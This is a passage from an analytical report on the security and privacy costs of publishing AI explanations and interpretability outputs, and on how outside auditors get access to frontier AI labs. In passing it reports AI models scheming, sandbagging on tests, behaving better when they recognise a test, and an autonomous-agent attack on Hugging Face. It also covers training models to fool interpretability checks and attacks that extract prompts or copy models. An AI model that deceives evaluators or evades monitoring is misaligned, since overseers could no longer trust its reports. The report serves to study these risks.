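The findings about applicants and fraudsters carry over to large models most directly, because these people need an explanation of how a decision depends on its inputs. If the bank replaced its formula with a language model but kept sending out counterfactuals, a refused applicant would still learn which figures to fake. The applicant wouldn't need to copy the whole model, which would be much harder.

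Rivals have good substitutes for full reasoning traces. General findings about training are different because they can help a rival even if they come from someone else's model.

The case for withholding is strongest against a data thief. Nikolaou and colleagues recovered exact prompts from activations, and a thief may have no other way to get a prompt from a real conversation. One leaked file may contain everything the thief wants without any need to query the model, so the limits on what readers can learn from a fixed report offer no protection. The recovery method requires the model's parameters, so the danger is clearest when the model is open-weight or the thief has stolen a closed one.

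A state that stole a closed model's parameters could produce activations, dictionaries and attribution graphs itself, so the developer's decision not to publish them would no longer protect anything. Stored records of users' conversations would still need protection, because the state couldn't regenerate them from the parameters alone.

### Open-weight models as a substitute

One objection to keeping interpretability outputs secret is that open-weight models already give attackers full access to systems much like the closed ones. The objection is strongest for attackers who want forbidden help, because they can usually use any model that will answer. Researchers have used internal access to weaken safety training in open-weight models. A closed model's interpretability charts would add little for these attackers unless they want help that open models can't provide.

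An attacker who has to understand one particular closed model is in a worse position. In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) measured how well open models stand in for closed ones. They gave eleven models yes-or-no questions about short passages, then removed one sentence at a time and recorded how much each model's confidence changed. They compared models using r², the share of the variation in one model's results that a linear formula can predict from the other's. Between open and closed models, the median r² was 0.67 for the answers and 0.40 for the effects of removing sentences.

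Chlenski and colleagues summarise this pattern as models agreeing on answers and disagreeing on reasons, but their own checks weaken the contrast. Two models that both know the right answer will agree on it however they reached it. When the correct answer was yes, median agreement across all pairs of models was 0.50 on answers and 0.43 on reasons. When it was no, the medians were 0.41 and 0.43. The firmer result is that models agree only moderately on reasons, however one measures their agreement on answers. Agreement on reasons fell to 0.17 when the researchers removed single words instead of sentences.

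Even moderate agreement between models can be useful to an attacker. The open-weight model Qwen 2.5-14B identified the sentence that most influenced GPT-4o's answer 82 percent of the time on the third of prompts where one sentence gave the strongest support. Random guessing would have been right 29 percent of the time, and choosing the sentence that shared the most words with the question would have been right 63 percent of the time. On the other prompts, Qwen's rate fell to 47 percent. An attacker would therefore get a fair guide to the easy cases, though they could have worked out many of these by reading the passage.

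Agreement may also depend on the stage of processing. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that the similarity between models' activations, on a scale from zero to one, is 0.875 before the models settle on an answer and 0.274 afterwards. It concludes that findings about how models process their input should transfer between designs, while findings about reasoning in the later layers probably won't. Costa and Tolooshams cite evidence that repeated training runs can produce different feature dictionaries, so a finding about one dictionary's entries may have no exact match in another.

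*Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026) gives more reason for optimism about transfer, but its method requires access to both models' activations, which users of closed models don't have. The researchers built simple tools on one open model and converted them for use on another. One tool uses a model's activations to judge whether a review is positive. To convert it, they ran the same prompts through both models and fitted a linear formula that turns one model's activations into the other's. Across 110 pairs of models, the converted tool was 82 percent accurate when they fitted the formula on ordinary questions. It was 90 percent accurate when they added some unlabelled reviews, which matches the average for a tool built directly on the second model.

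A tool for picking out correct answers was more sensitive to the prompts used in fitting. On a set of science questions, the version fitted on ordinary questions achieved only 16 percent of the accuracy gain from the second model's own tool. Adding unlabelled questions paired with possible answers raised this to 88 percent. So a tool built for one model can work well on another, but only if the person converting it can read both models' activations on suitable prompts. A closed model's API doesn't provide these activations, and Armstrong and colleagues point out that someone who had access to them could build such a tool directly on the target, at least for some tasks.

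Open models are thus a better substitute for some attackers than for others. An applicant trying to learn the bank's rule or a thief after a private conversation would not find it in a downloaded model. Open models are also a worse substitute here than an attacker's own detector was in the malware research, where it ranked features almost exactly as the target did. Withholding a closed model's internals may therefore protect more than the classifier experiments suggest.

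### What withholding costs

Secrecy also does more harm to research because open models are imperfect substitutes for closed ones. Outside researchers can't learn everything about a closed model by studying open models, so some facts about it will stay unknown unless the company discloses them or lets others examine the model. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) concludes that closed models in their current state are generally unsuitable for research that evaluates, compares or interprets models.

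Researchers have used token probabilities to recover hidden prompts, design details and a small share of some models' parameters. But Chlenski and colleagues also used them to compare the reasons behind closed models' answers with those behind open models' answers. They had to leave out the Claude and GPT-5 families because neither gives users any probabilities. When companies withhold token probabilities, outsiders lose one of the few ways to check whether findings about open models apply to the closed models that people use.

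The balance is easier to judge for some other outputs. Readers lose little when activations from real users' conversations are withheld, because an invented prompt usually works as well. A chart of averages reveals so little that even a small benefit to readers justifies publishing it. The case for publishing full reasoning traces is less clear, because hiding them hurts users and nobody outside the companies has measured how much a leading model's traces would help a rival.

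### Helping rivals build better models

Publishing interpretability research carries a risk that the classifier attacks don't involve. A loan applicant's counterfactual might help a rival copy the bank's model, but it wouldn't help anyone design better models in general. A discovery about how language models work might, and a rival could apply it to its own model without attacking anyone. Such a discovery is more useful to rivals the more models it applies to, whether it came from an open model or a closed one.

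In *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, Hobbhahn and Chan (2023) asked whether such findings might improve AI systems' abilities faster than they improve safety. They argued that publishing lets more people build on each other's results, brings in newcomers, and exposes mistakes to criticism. They also described three ways it could speed up AI development: a study might directly reveal a better design, it might inspire someone else to find one, or its tools might help engineers test changes more quickly. They knew of two cases where a study had inspired a better design, but none where one had directly revealed it.

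One of the two was H3, a language model design from December 2022. Most language models use attention, which compares every token with the others, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the computation. H3 mostly replaces attention with a method that needs only slightly more than twice the computation when the length doubles. Its designers drew on Anthropic's research into induction heads, parts of a network that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict what followed it. They used tasks based on this ability to find out what the alternatives to attention lacked.

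People disagree about how much H3 shows. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, 2025) lists it among many cases in which interpretability led to better models. Someone replying to *Interpretability externalities case study*, a discussion of H3 on the forum LessWrong, knew of no advance of this kind that had contributed to a state-of-the-art model. Both can be right, because a new design can beat its predecessors in a paper without any leading company adopting it. Adoption matters more for the risk from publishing, and a discovery counts against publication only if developers wouldn't soon have made it anyway.

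The lack of harm so far could mean that the risk is small or that the field is young. Hobbhahn and Chan suspected that the field is young, because a tool good enough to make models safer would probably also be good enough to make them more capable. A contributor who signed as Lucius went further. He thought that researchers would have to understand a model well enough to write one by hand before they could reliably detect deception, and that this understanding would probably make models much more capable. If he is right, the fact that early work did no harm is no evidence that later work will be safe, and researchers should agree on confidentiality rules before they need them.

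Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, also expected success to help on both fronts, but he opposed general secrecy. He thought researchers could reasonably ask whether a result would directly help someone build more capable models, but that trying to predict every indirect effect would paralyse the field. He cared more about choosing good projects than about deciding afterwards what to publish. Stephen Casper pointed out that many methods for making models easier to interpret also make them perform worse, which gives rivals little reason to copy them. Nate Soares favoured a large research community that would share its results only among its members and promise not to use them to build more capable models.

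Commenters on *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* disagreed about how interpretability makes progress. If it depends on a few deep insights, a small trusted group could find them, and secrecy would do relatively little harm. One commenter quoted the opposite view, that interpretability improves as software does, through thousands of users who report faults and make small changes. In that case, secrecy would prevent most progress. Another argued that publishing was likely to help safety more than capabilities, because so few people worked on interpretability compared with those trying to make models more capable.

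Hobbhahn and Chan recommended deciding case by case what to publish. If work had a high potential to improve models, researchers would first show it to a few trusted people. They would publish the rest widely. Hobbhahn and Chan put basic insights into how networks operate in the riskier group. They thought methods for detecting something in a model, such as probes, were less risky, and that another example of a known kind of circuit carried very little risk. By this standard, most of the charts and graphs that developers publish about particular models would be safe to release. *The Defender's Advantage of Interpretability* argues that the right tools, used correctly, help safety much more than capabilities, though it accepts that some interpretability research is risky.

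Later exchanges repeated the dispute with somewhat more evidence. *A Rocket–Interpretability Analogy*, a 2024 essay, warned that AI companies would use interpretability to find inefficiencies in their models. One commenter replied that nobody had yet used interpretability to make a major contribution that wouldn't have happened otherwise. In 2025, Potts thought the field had clearer successes in improving models than in making them safe. For example, when OpenAI's GPT-4o became too flattering, people noticed the problem from its behaviour and fixed it by changing its training and instructions, with no known help from interpretability.

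By 2026, improving models had become an explicit business aim. Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* describes the company's plan to use interpretability during training. In its example, a model is trained on simple mathematics written in the style of a pirate. Ordinary training would teach it both the mathematics and the accent. Goodfire wants to identify which internal features each lesson would change, then let the model learn only the mathematics. It expects this to make training dramatically more efficient in its use of computing power.

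Goodfire says that it isn't trying to build a general superintelligence or AI that improves itself, and that it wants to speed up alignment methods because others are already racing. But developers with different intentions can use any method it publishes. Goodfire also says its current techniques shape relatively simple behaviours, so its plan is still a forecast and doesn't yet show that interpretability gives a leading developer a large advantage.

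Developers could also train a model to satisfy the tools meant to check it. Hobbhahn and Chan compared publishing such tools to leaking a test. Critics quoted in *Goodfire and training on interpretability* argue that training against any interpretability method eventually makes that method unreliable. Goodfire answers that its detector for invented facts kept working through billions of tokens of reinforcement learning. During training, the company applied the detector to a frozen copy of the model, which couldn't learn to fool it. Goodfire also suggests training with one set of methods and testing with another, but acknowledges that this is untested. If the critics are right, developers and auditors may need to keep some of their testing methods private even when the results are safe to publish.

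## What outside auditors see and what they may publish

An auditor can read confidential material without publishing it. The bank, for example, could let an auditor study its formula and its files on past borrowers, but publish only the conclusion that the formula disadvantages women. AI companies also release information in two steps, first to the auditor and then to the public, and each step has its own risks.

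Auditors' privileged access is one of the five ways an explanation can reach an attacker, even though auditors don't set out to trick or copy the models they examine. Even if an auditor publishes nothing, a thief could steal what the company showed them, or one of their employees could join a rival and bring what they learned. Publication adds a different risk, because an honest account of a model's dangers may teach other developers how to build a better model.

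### The case for letting auditors in

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), by Stephen Casper and colleagues, argues that auditors need more than black-box access. With white-box access, an auditor can search for failures more efficiently, study how the model reaches its answers, and retrain it to find abilities that safety training has suppressed. The paper also calls for "outside-the-box" access, which includes training data, code, documentation and the results of the company's own tests.

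In the evasion experiments by Quan and colleagues, gradients greatly reduced the number of queries needed to make an image classifier err. An auditor looking for the same errors in order to report them would save just as many queries.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues more broadly that outside testers need to see more than the final version of a model shortly before its release, which until recently was often all they saw. Apollo tests whether AI models covertly work against their developers. Its chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, wrote with Chan in 2023 about the risks of publishing interpretability research. Apollo gives three reasons for wider access. A model can do serious damage inside the company developing it long before release. The danger also depends on how the company monitors the model and responds to warning signs,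 which nobody can judge from the model alone. And a model that recognises a test may behave better than it otherwise would.

Apollo's main example is an attack by OpenAI's own autonomous systems on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The problem arose much earlier in development than the final version, so tests of that version could not have caught it. Apollo concludes that outside evaluators need to work inside the company with the same access as employees. Apollo has a stake in this conclusion because it hopes to do the work itself, but the example is a good one.

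Interpretability helps auditors mainly with models that recognise when they are being tested. Descriptions of Claude Opus 4.6's activations suggested that it sometimes recognised a test without mentioning it in its output, which an auditor reading only the output would have missed. To judge a company's monitoring, an auditor needs logs and conversations with staff more than activations.

Reasoning traces can also reveal behaviour that doesn't show in a model's answers. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reports that several organisations read the raw reasoning of early versions of its models. This let them identify cases of scheming and of sandbagging (deliberately underperforming on a test) that might not have been visible otherwise.

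Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said that the quality of an audit depends on evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests as well as access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

### The arrangements of late 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then promised to give them "employee-like access" too, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

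Anthropic moved first with *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026), which announced employee-like access for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Six METR staff work in Anthropic's offices on company-supplied equipment, and Anthropic compares them to the examiners regulators station inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators, including SecureBio and Accenture, get less access and more limited rights to publish.

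Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of the information could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of training and computing power. It wants evaluators to study this material on the public's behalf, then publish evidence and reasoned conclusions. It also wants them to hold no shares in the company they evaluate.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November and covered four organisations, each with its own assignment. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's description of the assignments in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). Two of the assessors also explained their terms, Apollo Research in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce, a nonprofit that studies the behaviour of AI models, in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

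| Assessor at OpenAI | Task | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected models and training checkpoints, training data, test results, monitoring systems, some researchers |
| Goodfire | Monitor and debug training runs | Model internals, through Goodfire's own software |
| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Samples from checkpoints, records of training and tests, monitoring records |
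| Transluce | Judge the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | A handful of models, their raw reasoning, selected tests, many past transcripts |

Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months, and Transluce will be there for six weeks from early December. OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's staff before they start work in its offices and on its devices. OpenAI will pay for computing, but Transluce accepts no payment for the work.

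OpenAI's rules also include cooling-off periods, which usually prevent people from joining a competitor for some time after an assignment. In a fast-moving field, most of what they saw will lose value while they wait. OpenAI can also ask assessors to delay publication, which makes sense when a report describes a weakness that the company hasn't fixed yet.

OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it can't ask Apollo to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently.

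Transluce controls the content of its report, but OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Apollo was concerned about these models in September because a model can do damage before anyone outside the company has used it. The complete version of the report goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can also hear complaints about access and redactions.

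### Whether auditors see inside the models

Goodfire is the only one of OpenAI's four assessors whose assignment centres on model internals. OpenAI says its own researchers are the primary audience for Goodfire's work, though Goodfire will also publish findings as the project continues. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire may well find important faults in OpenAI's training runs, but outsiders will depend on what the two companies choose to share.

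The other three assignments mostly involve text and records. Transluce's list of what it will see includes raw reasoning but not activations or parameters. METR can generate text with checkpoints. Employee-like access at Anthropic is broad enough to cover the company's interpretability tools, but the first big dispute over METR's findings there was not about those tools.

Reasoning traces are the interpretability output that outside auditors most clearly receive. The companies that took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* gave METR raw reasoning from their most capable internal models, then approved which non-public information it could disclose. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google hide this kind of text from customers, often to prevent distillation. Letting a few auditors read it gives little away as long as they don't pass it on, because a rival would want traces in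 bulk.

### The right to disclose the limits

OpenAI's terms were much stricter a year earlier. The contract extracts it published in November 2025 required assessors to get written approval before publishing. Confidential information included the outputs of unreleased models and the terms of the contract itself, so an assessor might have been unable to tell readers what it had agreed to leave out.

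Under the newer agreements, Apollo Research can explain the conditions it worked under, which it calls "meta-transparency". It can also tell readers how redactions affected its conclusions, and whether OpenAI declined to confirm something an employee had told Apollo. Transluce will publish a list of the access it requested and what OpenAI approved or declined.

Disclosing a gap in what an auditor saw does the company little harm and helps readers decide how far to trust the auditor's conclusions. If an auditor reports that it never saw the monitoring records, for instance, readers will know to discount its praise for the monitoring. They still won't know whether the missing records would have made the company look better or worse.

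### What companies have kept out of reports

METR's 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5 is the clearest case involving an interpretability output. METR's Lucas Sato listed three redactions: details and wording from an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts from reasoning traces, and some context about an interim report METR had sent to OpenAI. He said that none of them affected METR's conclusions or tone, and that company review was reasonable for a public document not meant as formal oversight.

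A few extracts would have been of little use for training a rival's model. Readers lost a little too, since they could see METR's interpretation of the reasoning but had less of the original text to check it against.

Companies also redact their own reports, sometimes after showing an auditor the full version. In 2025, Anthropic gave METR both redacted and unredacted drafts of a report on the risk that its models might commit sabotage, as METR (2025) explained in its review. For a later risk report, METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* drew on a version with five passages withheld from the public, so METR could at least judge whether the missing passages changed the argument. The review also drew on a draft of Anthropic's internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions.

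Anthropic made far more extensive redactions in November 2026, to METR's assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It also estimated, with substantial uncertainty, that AI use in research explained most of the acceleration. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it removed information that could help other developers move faster.

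METR used its right to disclose the limits by publishing a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. It found some of the redactions hard to describe without revealing what they covered. Much of the hidden evidence also had several plausible interpretations, and both METR's and Anthropic's researchers were unsure how to combine it. This ambiguity makes the redactions a bigger problem for readers, who have to trust METR to interpret the evidence well as well as report it accurately.

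On the same day, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) disagreed with part of Anthropic's account. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The power to redact evidence therefore didn't stop METR from publishing its disagreement.

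The evidence concerned research speed, not interpretability, so little can be inferred from the case about how Anthropic would treat an auditor's findings about activations or internal features. Anthropic's stated reason could still apply to some of those findings. For example, an account of how a training method changed a model's internal features might help a rival, although an attribution graph of how a model completed an acronym would hardly do so.

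A British parliamentary committee then asked for the full report. Pip White, who heads Anthropic's UK and Ireland business, declined in a letter of 4 December, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026). She wrote that the missing information was highly commercially sensitive and could accelerate other developers. She accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify, and called this a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess. She also said Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions.

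The committee's chair replied the same day in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (Byrne, 2026). He accepted that Anthropic might have a case for not publishing the material. But he argued that this did not justify refusing a confidential copy to a committee with a duty to scrutinise AI developers, and he asked for one by 11 December. He added that Anthropic's answer reinforced concerns that companies were putting competition ahead of public safety.

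Byrne's request would add another kind of reader, one who can check the auditor's work without making it public. OpenAI already has such a reader in the Safety and Security Committee, although that committee belongs to the foundation's own board. A parliamentary committee is more independent of the company, but giving it the material would also add to the risk of a leak.

### The dispute over who controls publication

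Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported in October, citing two people familiar with the talks, that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. A month earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had promised "editorial independence".

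The companies worried that published findings could reveal trade secrets, and that evaluators working in their offices could take proprietary information to rivals. According to one source, the talks covered having company employees observe the evaluators, and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. METR has since made agreements with both companies, so any such ban must apply to individuals, not whole organisations.

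Some experts told Reuters that without agreed standards or legislation, the companies could dictate how outsiders examine them. A person with knowledge of past dealings described a more basic problem, that the information a company most wants to protect can be the same information an evaluator needs to judge the risk. METR's assessment of Anthropic the following month was an example of this problem. The right to publish conclusions freely is much less useful if the company can remove most of the evidence for them.

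In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who has worked on METR's investigations, argues for publishing as much of the evidence as possible. Cotra thinks researchers understand too little about the risk of losing control of AI for an auditor simply to certify that a company is safe. If auditors publish their evidence, outside scientists can form their own views and judge which auditors are good, and other companies can try the safety methods themselves.

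Cotra observes that companies learn about each other's work mainly from public reports, because sharing details privately with competitors is legally and socially difficult. She counts this as an advantage of publishing, but Anthropic redacted METR's evidence because it feared that competitors would learn from it. Both may be right, about different kinds of information. Everyone is safer when a rival learns how to monitor its models better, whereas evidence about how to speed up AI research could intensify the competition. Interpretability findings can be of either kind, so a company and its auditor would have to argue over each one.

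Cotra accepts that some evidence will have to stay private. When METR investigated the Hugging Face attack, it published an appendix on its methods but not its prompts or code.

Critics of OpenAI's programme objected more to its narrow scope than to its redactions. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees. None could read the company's internal messages. If an employee OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Von Arx said employees help an evaluator find its blind spots, and an employee with a complaint may well keep quiet if the company will hear about it first.

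OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and can request official statements about things they learned informally. Transluce says its access isn't comparable to an employee's, but plans a broader assessment in early 2027. Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors and OpenAI's decision to act voluntarily, but concluded that the programme doesn't meet Altman's promise.

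### Auditors as targets for thieves

Two incidents at METR in 2026, described in *Update on Security at METR* (METR, 2026), show that thieves target auditors. METR believes that the intruders obtained no sensitive information, but calls the incidents near-misses.

In March, a METR researcher was running AI agents on a personal server. A flaw in the software disabled the login page and left the server open to the internet for several days. An intruder took a key to METR's account with an AI company and spent about $600,000 in credits over three weeks. METR was slow to notice because its own evaluations often use huge amounts of computing. The key worked only for models that were already public, and the researcher had no access to anything sensitive.

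In early May, attackers who seemed to want money, and perhaps access to advanced models, searched METR's public systems for weaknesses. Over the same period, METR had accidentally exposed a way to query the database behind its public collection of transcripts, and a bug also made unpublished data accessible. The database contained some sensitive data by mistake. An independent security researcher found and reported the bug. The attackers had briefly probed the same part of the system, but METR found no sign that they discovered the bug.

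METR defines sensitive data to include the outputs of private models and any outputs that contain hidden reasoning. The May mistake therefore exposed, at least in principle, the kind of material that companies had withheld from customers but shared with an auditor. METR doesn't give the number of transcripts, so it's hard to estimate how useful they would have been for distillation. A stolen key to a model's hidden reasoning would probably be worse than stolen transcripts, because the thief could ask new questions until someone noticed.

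METR already had detailed rules against leaks, which it set out in February in *How we protect confidential information* (METR, 2026). It sorts information into six levels of confidentiality and refers to unreleased models by animal codenames, such as "playful-panda". Only the researchers evaluating a model can see what it writes. Staff also learn not to deny having access to a model, because if they deny it in one case, their silence in another would suggest that they have access. Separating sensitive work from everything else limited the damage in March, because the careless researcher held no secret information. The separation failed in May because someone had put sensitive data in the wrong database.

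After these incidents, METR hired a security lead and moved its public services to a separate system. Few organisations publish their near-misses in such detail, so METR's record may look worse than that of an auditor that has weaker security but discloses nothing. Both incidents involved computers that METR or its staff controlled. Auditors who work on a company's own machines, as METR's team at Anthropic and Transluce's at OpenAI do, have less to lose from a break-in at their own offices. But the company may be able to see which files they open, and so learn what they suspect before they write their report.

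## Ways to release less, and what they cost

Having auditors work on a company's own computers, as METR's staff do at Anthropic, doesn't help a loan applicant whose explanation report has leaked, or a past borrower whose record a stranger can detect through the bank's explanations. Most protections are similarly narrow. Oksuz and colleagues recommend judging each one by the asset it protects and by how the attacker gets the explanation:

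| Protection | Asset | Where it helps | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differentially private training | Training records | Anything computed from the trained model alone | Formal guarantee, also tested |
| Clipping, masking and noise | Training records | Explanations returned on request | Tested on images |
| Private counterfactuals | The model | Explanations returned on request | Tested on tables of data |
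| Query limits and monitoring | The model | Repeated requests | Partial or indirect |
| Access rules and deletion dates for stored reports | The person explained | Leaked or stolen reports | Proposed |
| Tighter limits on insiders and auditors | Training records, the model | Privileged access | Proposed |
| Privacy tests before release | Training records | Summary models and other permanent releases | Proposed |

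None of the measures applied to explanations stops attackers from working out their own from the model's predictions. To hinder them, an organisation would have to restrict the predictions as well, for example by returning "approve" or "refuse" without a probability.

### What differentially private training covers

A training method is differentially private if adding or removing any one record barely changes the chance of any result. For any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible models, the method M must satisfy

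Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

A smaller ε gives stronger protection, and δ is a tiny allowance for the guarantee to fail. The usual method for neural networks is DP-SGD. At each training step, it limits how much any single record can change the model's parameters, then adds random noise to the combined change.

The guarantee also covers explanations computed from the finished model alone, because further calculation can't recover information that training has hidden. It doesn't cover explanation methods that use the private records again, as SHAP does if it averages over real borrowers' data. Neel Patel, Reza Shokri and Yair Zick designed explanations that protect these records separately.

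The guarantee protects the past borrowers in the training data, but not a new applicant or the bank's model. Suppose the noise added in private training changes the scorer's weights from 2, −3 and 0.5 to 2.2, −2.7 and 0.4. The refused applicant's attributions become 2.2, −2.7 and 0.8. A stranger who knows the new weights can still divide the attributions by them to recover the applicant's exact details. A gradient would also reveal the new weights, which the bank now uses, so someone could copy the model.

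Even for training records, the protection depends on ε. If S is the set of models that would lead an attacker to flag a particular borrower as part of the training data, the formula limits the share of training records the attacker can find to e^ε times the false-positive rate, plus δ. At a false-positive rate of one in a thousand, an ε of 1 keeps that share below about 0.3 percent. When ε is above about 6.9, e^ε is more than 1,000, so the limit exceeds 100 percent and rules out almost nothing.

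Noise can defeat a known attack without giving a meaningful guarantee. Liu and colleagues' attack on CIFAR-100 photographs used Grad-CAM heat maps to find 5 percent of the training images. DP-SGD cut this to 0.2 percent with an ε of 200,000, which is too large to guarantee protection against a better attack. It also lowered the classifier's accuracy by 11 percentage points and made the heat maps no more informative than the output of a simple edge detector that ignores the model. Pawelczyk and colleagues point out that private training may also move the decision boundary, which can make the advice in a counterfactual harder for loan applicants to follow.

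### Altering attributions before release

Changing the explanation doesn't affect the model's accuracy. *DeepLeak* tests three changes: clipping extreme values, setting weak ones to zero (masking), and adding noise. The refused applicant's attributions were 2 for income, −3 for debt and 1 for years in the job. Clipping at 2 in either direction would give 2, −2 and 1. Masking values between −1.5 and 1.5 would then leave 2, −2 and 0, and noise might turn these into 1.9, −2.1 and 0.2. The applicant could no longer tell that debt mattered more than income, or that their years in the job had helped at all.

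For methods with adjustable settings, such as LIME and SHAP, *DeepLeak* tunes those settings instead, for example by dividing an image into fewer regions. Across 15 explanation methods, its changes reduced membership leakage by 46.5 to 95 percent, with an average utility loss of at most 3.3 percent. The table gives examples, measured as the percentage of training images found with one false alarm per thousand. The Anchors method finds conditions sufficient to fix a prediction.

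| Explanation and images | Default settings | *DeepLeak*'s changes | DP-SGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, CIFAR-10 photographs | 5.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| LIME, road signs | 21.5 | 0.1 | 18.5 |
| Integrated gradients, road signs | 43.5 | 15.9 | 0.4 |
| Anchors, CIFAR-100 photographs | 43.3 | 20.0 | 62.3 |

DP-SGD's failures don't contradict its guarantee, because ε was between 8 and 10, too high for the guarantee to rule them out. DP-SGD lowered accuracy by 2.5 to 10 percent, depending on the images. On CIFAR-100, accuracy fell by 8 percent with an ε of 10. Liu and colleagues saw a larger drop with far weaker protection, so the size of the drop must depend heavily on the classifier and how its developers train it.

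The starting figures may exaggerate the risk. The researchers trained their attack on images from the target's training set and other images from a different distribution, so it may partly have learned to tell the two distributions apart. When both sets of images came from the same distribution, the attack identified at most 0.5 percent of the CIFAR-10 training images.

The 3.3 percent figure is also weak evidence that the explanations remained useful. *DeepLeak* measures utility by stability, meaning how little an explanation changes when the input changes slightly. A bank that sent every applicant the same three numbers would get a perfect score for stability. On heat maps of road signs, masking alone more than doubled the instability, while adding noise alone appeared to reduce it by 88 percent. The researchers also tried measuring faithfulness but dropped the measure because its values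 varied wildly between methods.

A defence that beats one attack may fail against an attacker who adapts to it. Oksuz and colleagues point out that attackers can combine repeated noisy explanations, and averaging 100 of them cuts independent noise to a tenth.

Changes that reduce membership leakage may do little to prevent model copying. In *Explanation-based data-free model extraction attacks*, Yan, Hou and colleagues (2023) tried a simple perturbation of the explanations used in their attack. According to Oksuz and colleagues, it changed the attack's accuracy by only 0.49 percentage points on house numbers and 0.65 on CIFAR-10, so an explanation can look different to a person and still be almost as useful for training a copy.

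Other defences have been tested against only one kind of attack. *XRAND* (2023) randomises feature attributions to hide which features a malware classifier relies on, so that attackers can't use those features to design a backdoor. Nobody has shown that it prevents attackers from copying the model or protects personal data.

### Counterfactuals that give less away

In *Knowledge Distillation-Based Model Extraction Attack using GAN-based Private Counterfactual Explanations*, Ezzeddine, Ayoub and Giordano (2024) added noise while training a counterfactual generator so that its output would resemble real records less closely. On a credit dataset, an attacker with 50 to 200 ordinary counterfactuals built copies that agreed with the target model on 83 to 87 percent of cases. With counterfactuals from the generator trained with noise, agreement fell to between 60 and 75 percent.

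Making the counterfactuals private removed most of the advantage they gave an attacker. As the number of queries rose to 1,000, agreement rose from 57 to 79 percent for copies trained without counterfactuals and from 60 to 83 percent for copies trained on private ones. On housing data, copies trained on private counterfactuals did worse, reaching 68 percent agreement compared with 75 percent for copies trained without any.

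Differential privacy doesn't limit how closely a copy can match a model, so it doesn't guarantee these results. The noise hindered the copier by making the counterfactuals worse for everyone, including honest users. On the credit data, an ordinary counterfactual raised the model's probability for the desired outcome by an average of 24 percentage points, and a private one raised it by 12. On the fraud data, the gain fell from 70 points to 45, and on the housing data it didn't fall. Ezzeddine and colleagues measured these gains on randomly generated records, so the effect on real applicants could be larger or smaller.

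A follow-up paper, *On the interplay of Explainability, Privacy and Predictive Performance* (Ezzeddine, Akel and colleagues), compared adding noise to the model with adding it to the counterfactual generator. On housing data, a copy built with 1,000 queries agreed with the unprotected model 80 percent of the time. A privately trained model was nearly as easy to copy, with 75 to 76 percent agreement. Adding the most noise to the generator instead lowered agreement to 72 percent, and protecting both lowered it to about 70 percent.

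The losses were much larger than these gains. At the highest noise level, the average benefit of following a counterfactual on the housing data fell from 49 percentage points to 5.5. A loan applicant given advice that poor might go from a 30 percent rating to 36 percent and be refused again. Noise in the model reduced its accuracy instead, from 94 to 85 percent in a test that used brain recordings to detect whether people's eyes were open.

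### Unprotected outputs and limits on queries

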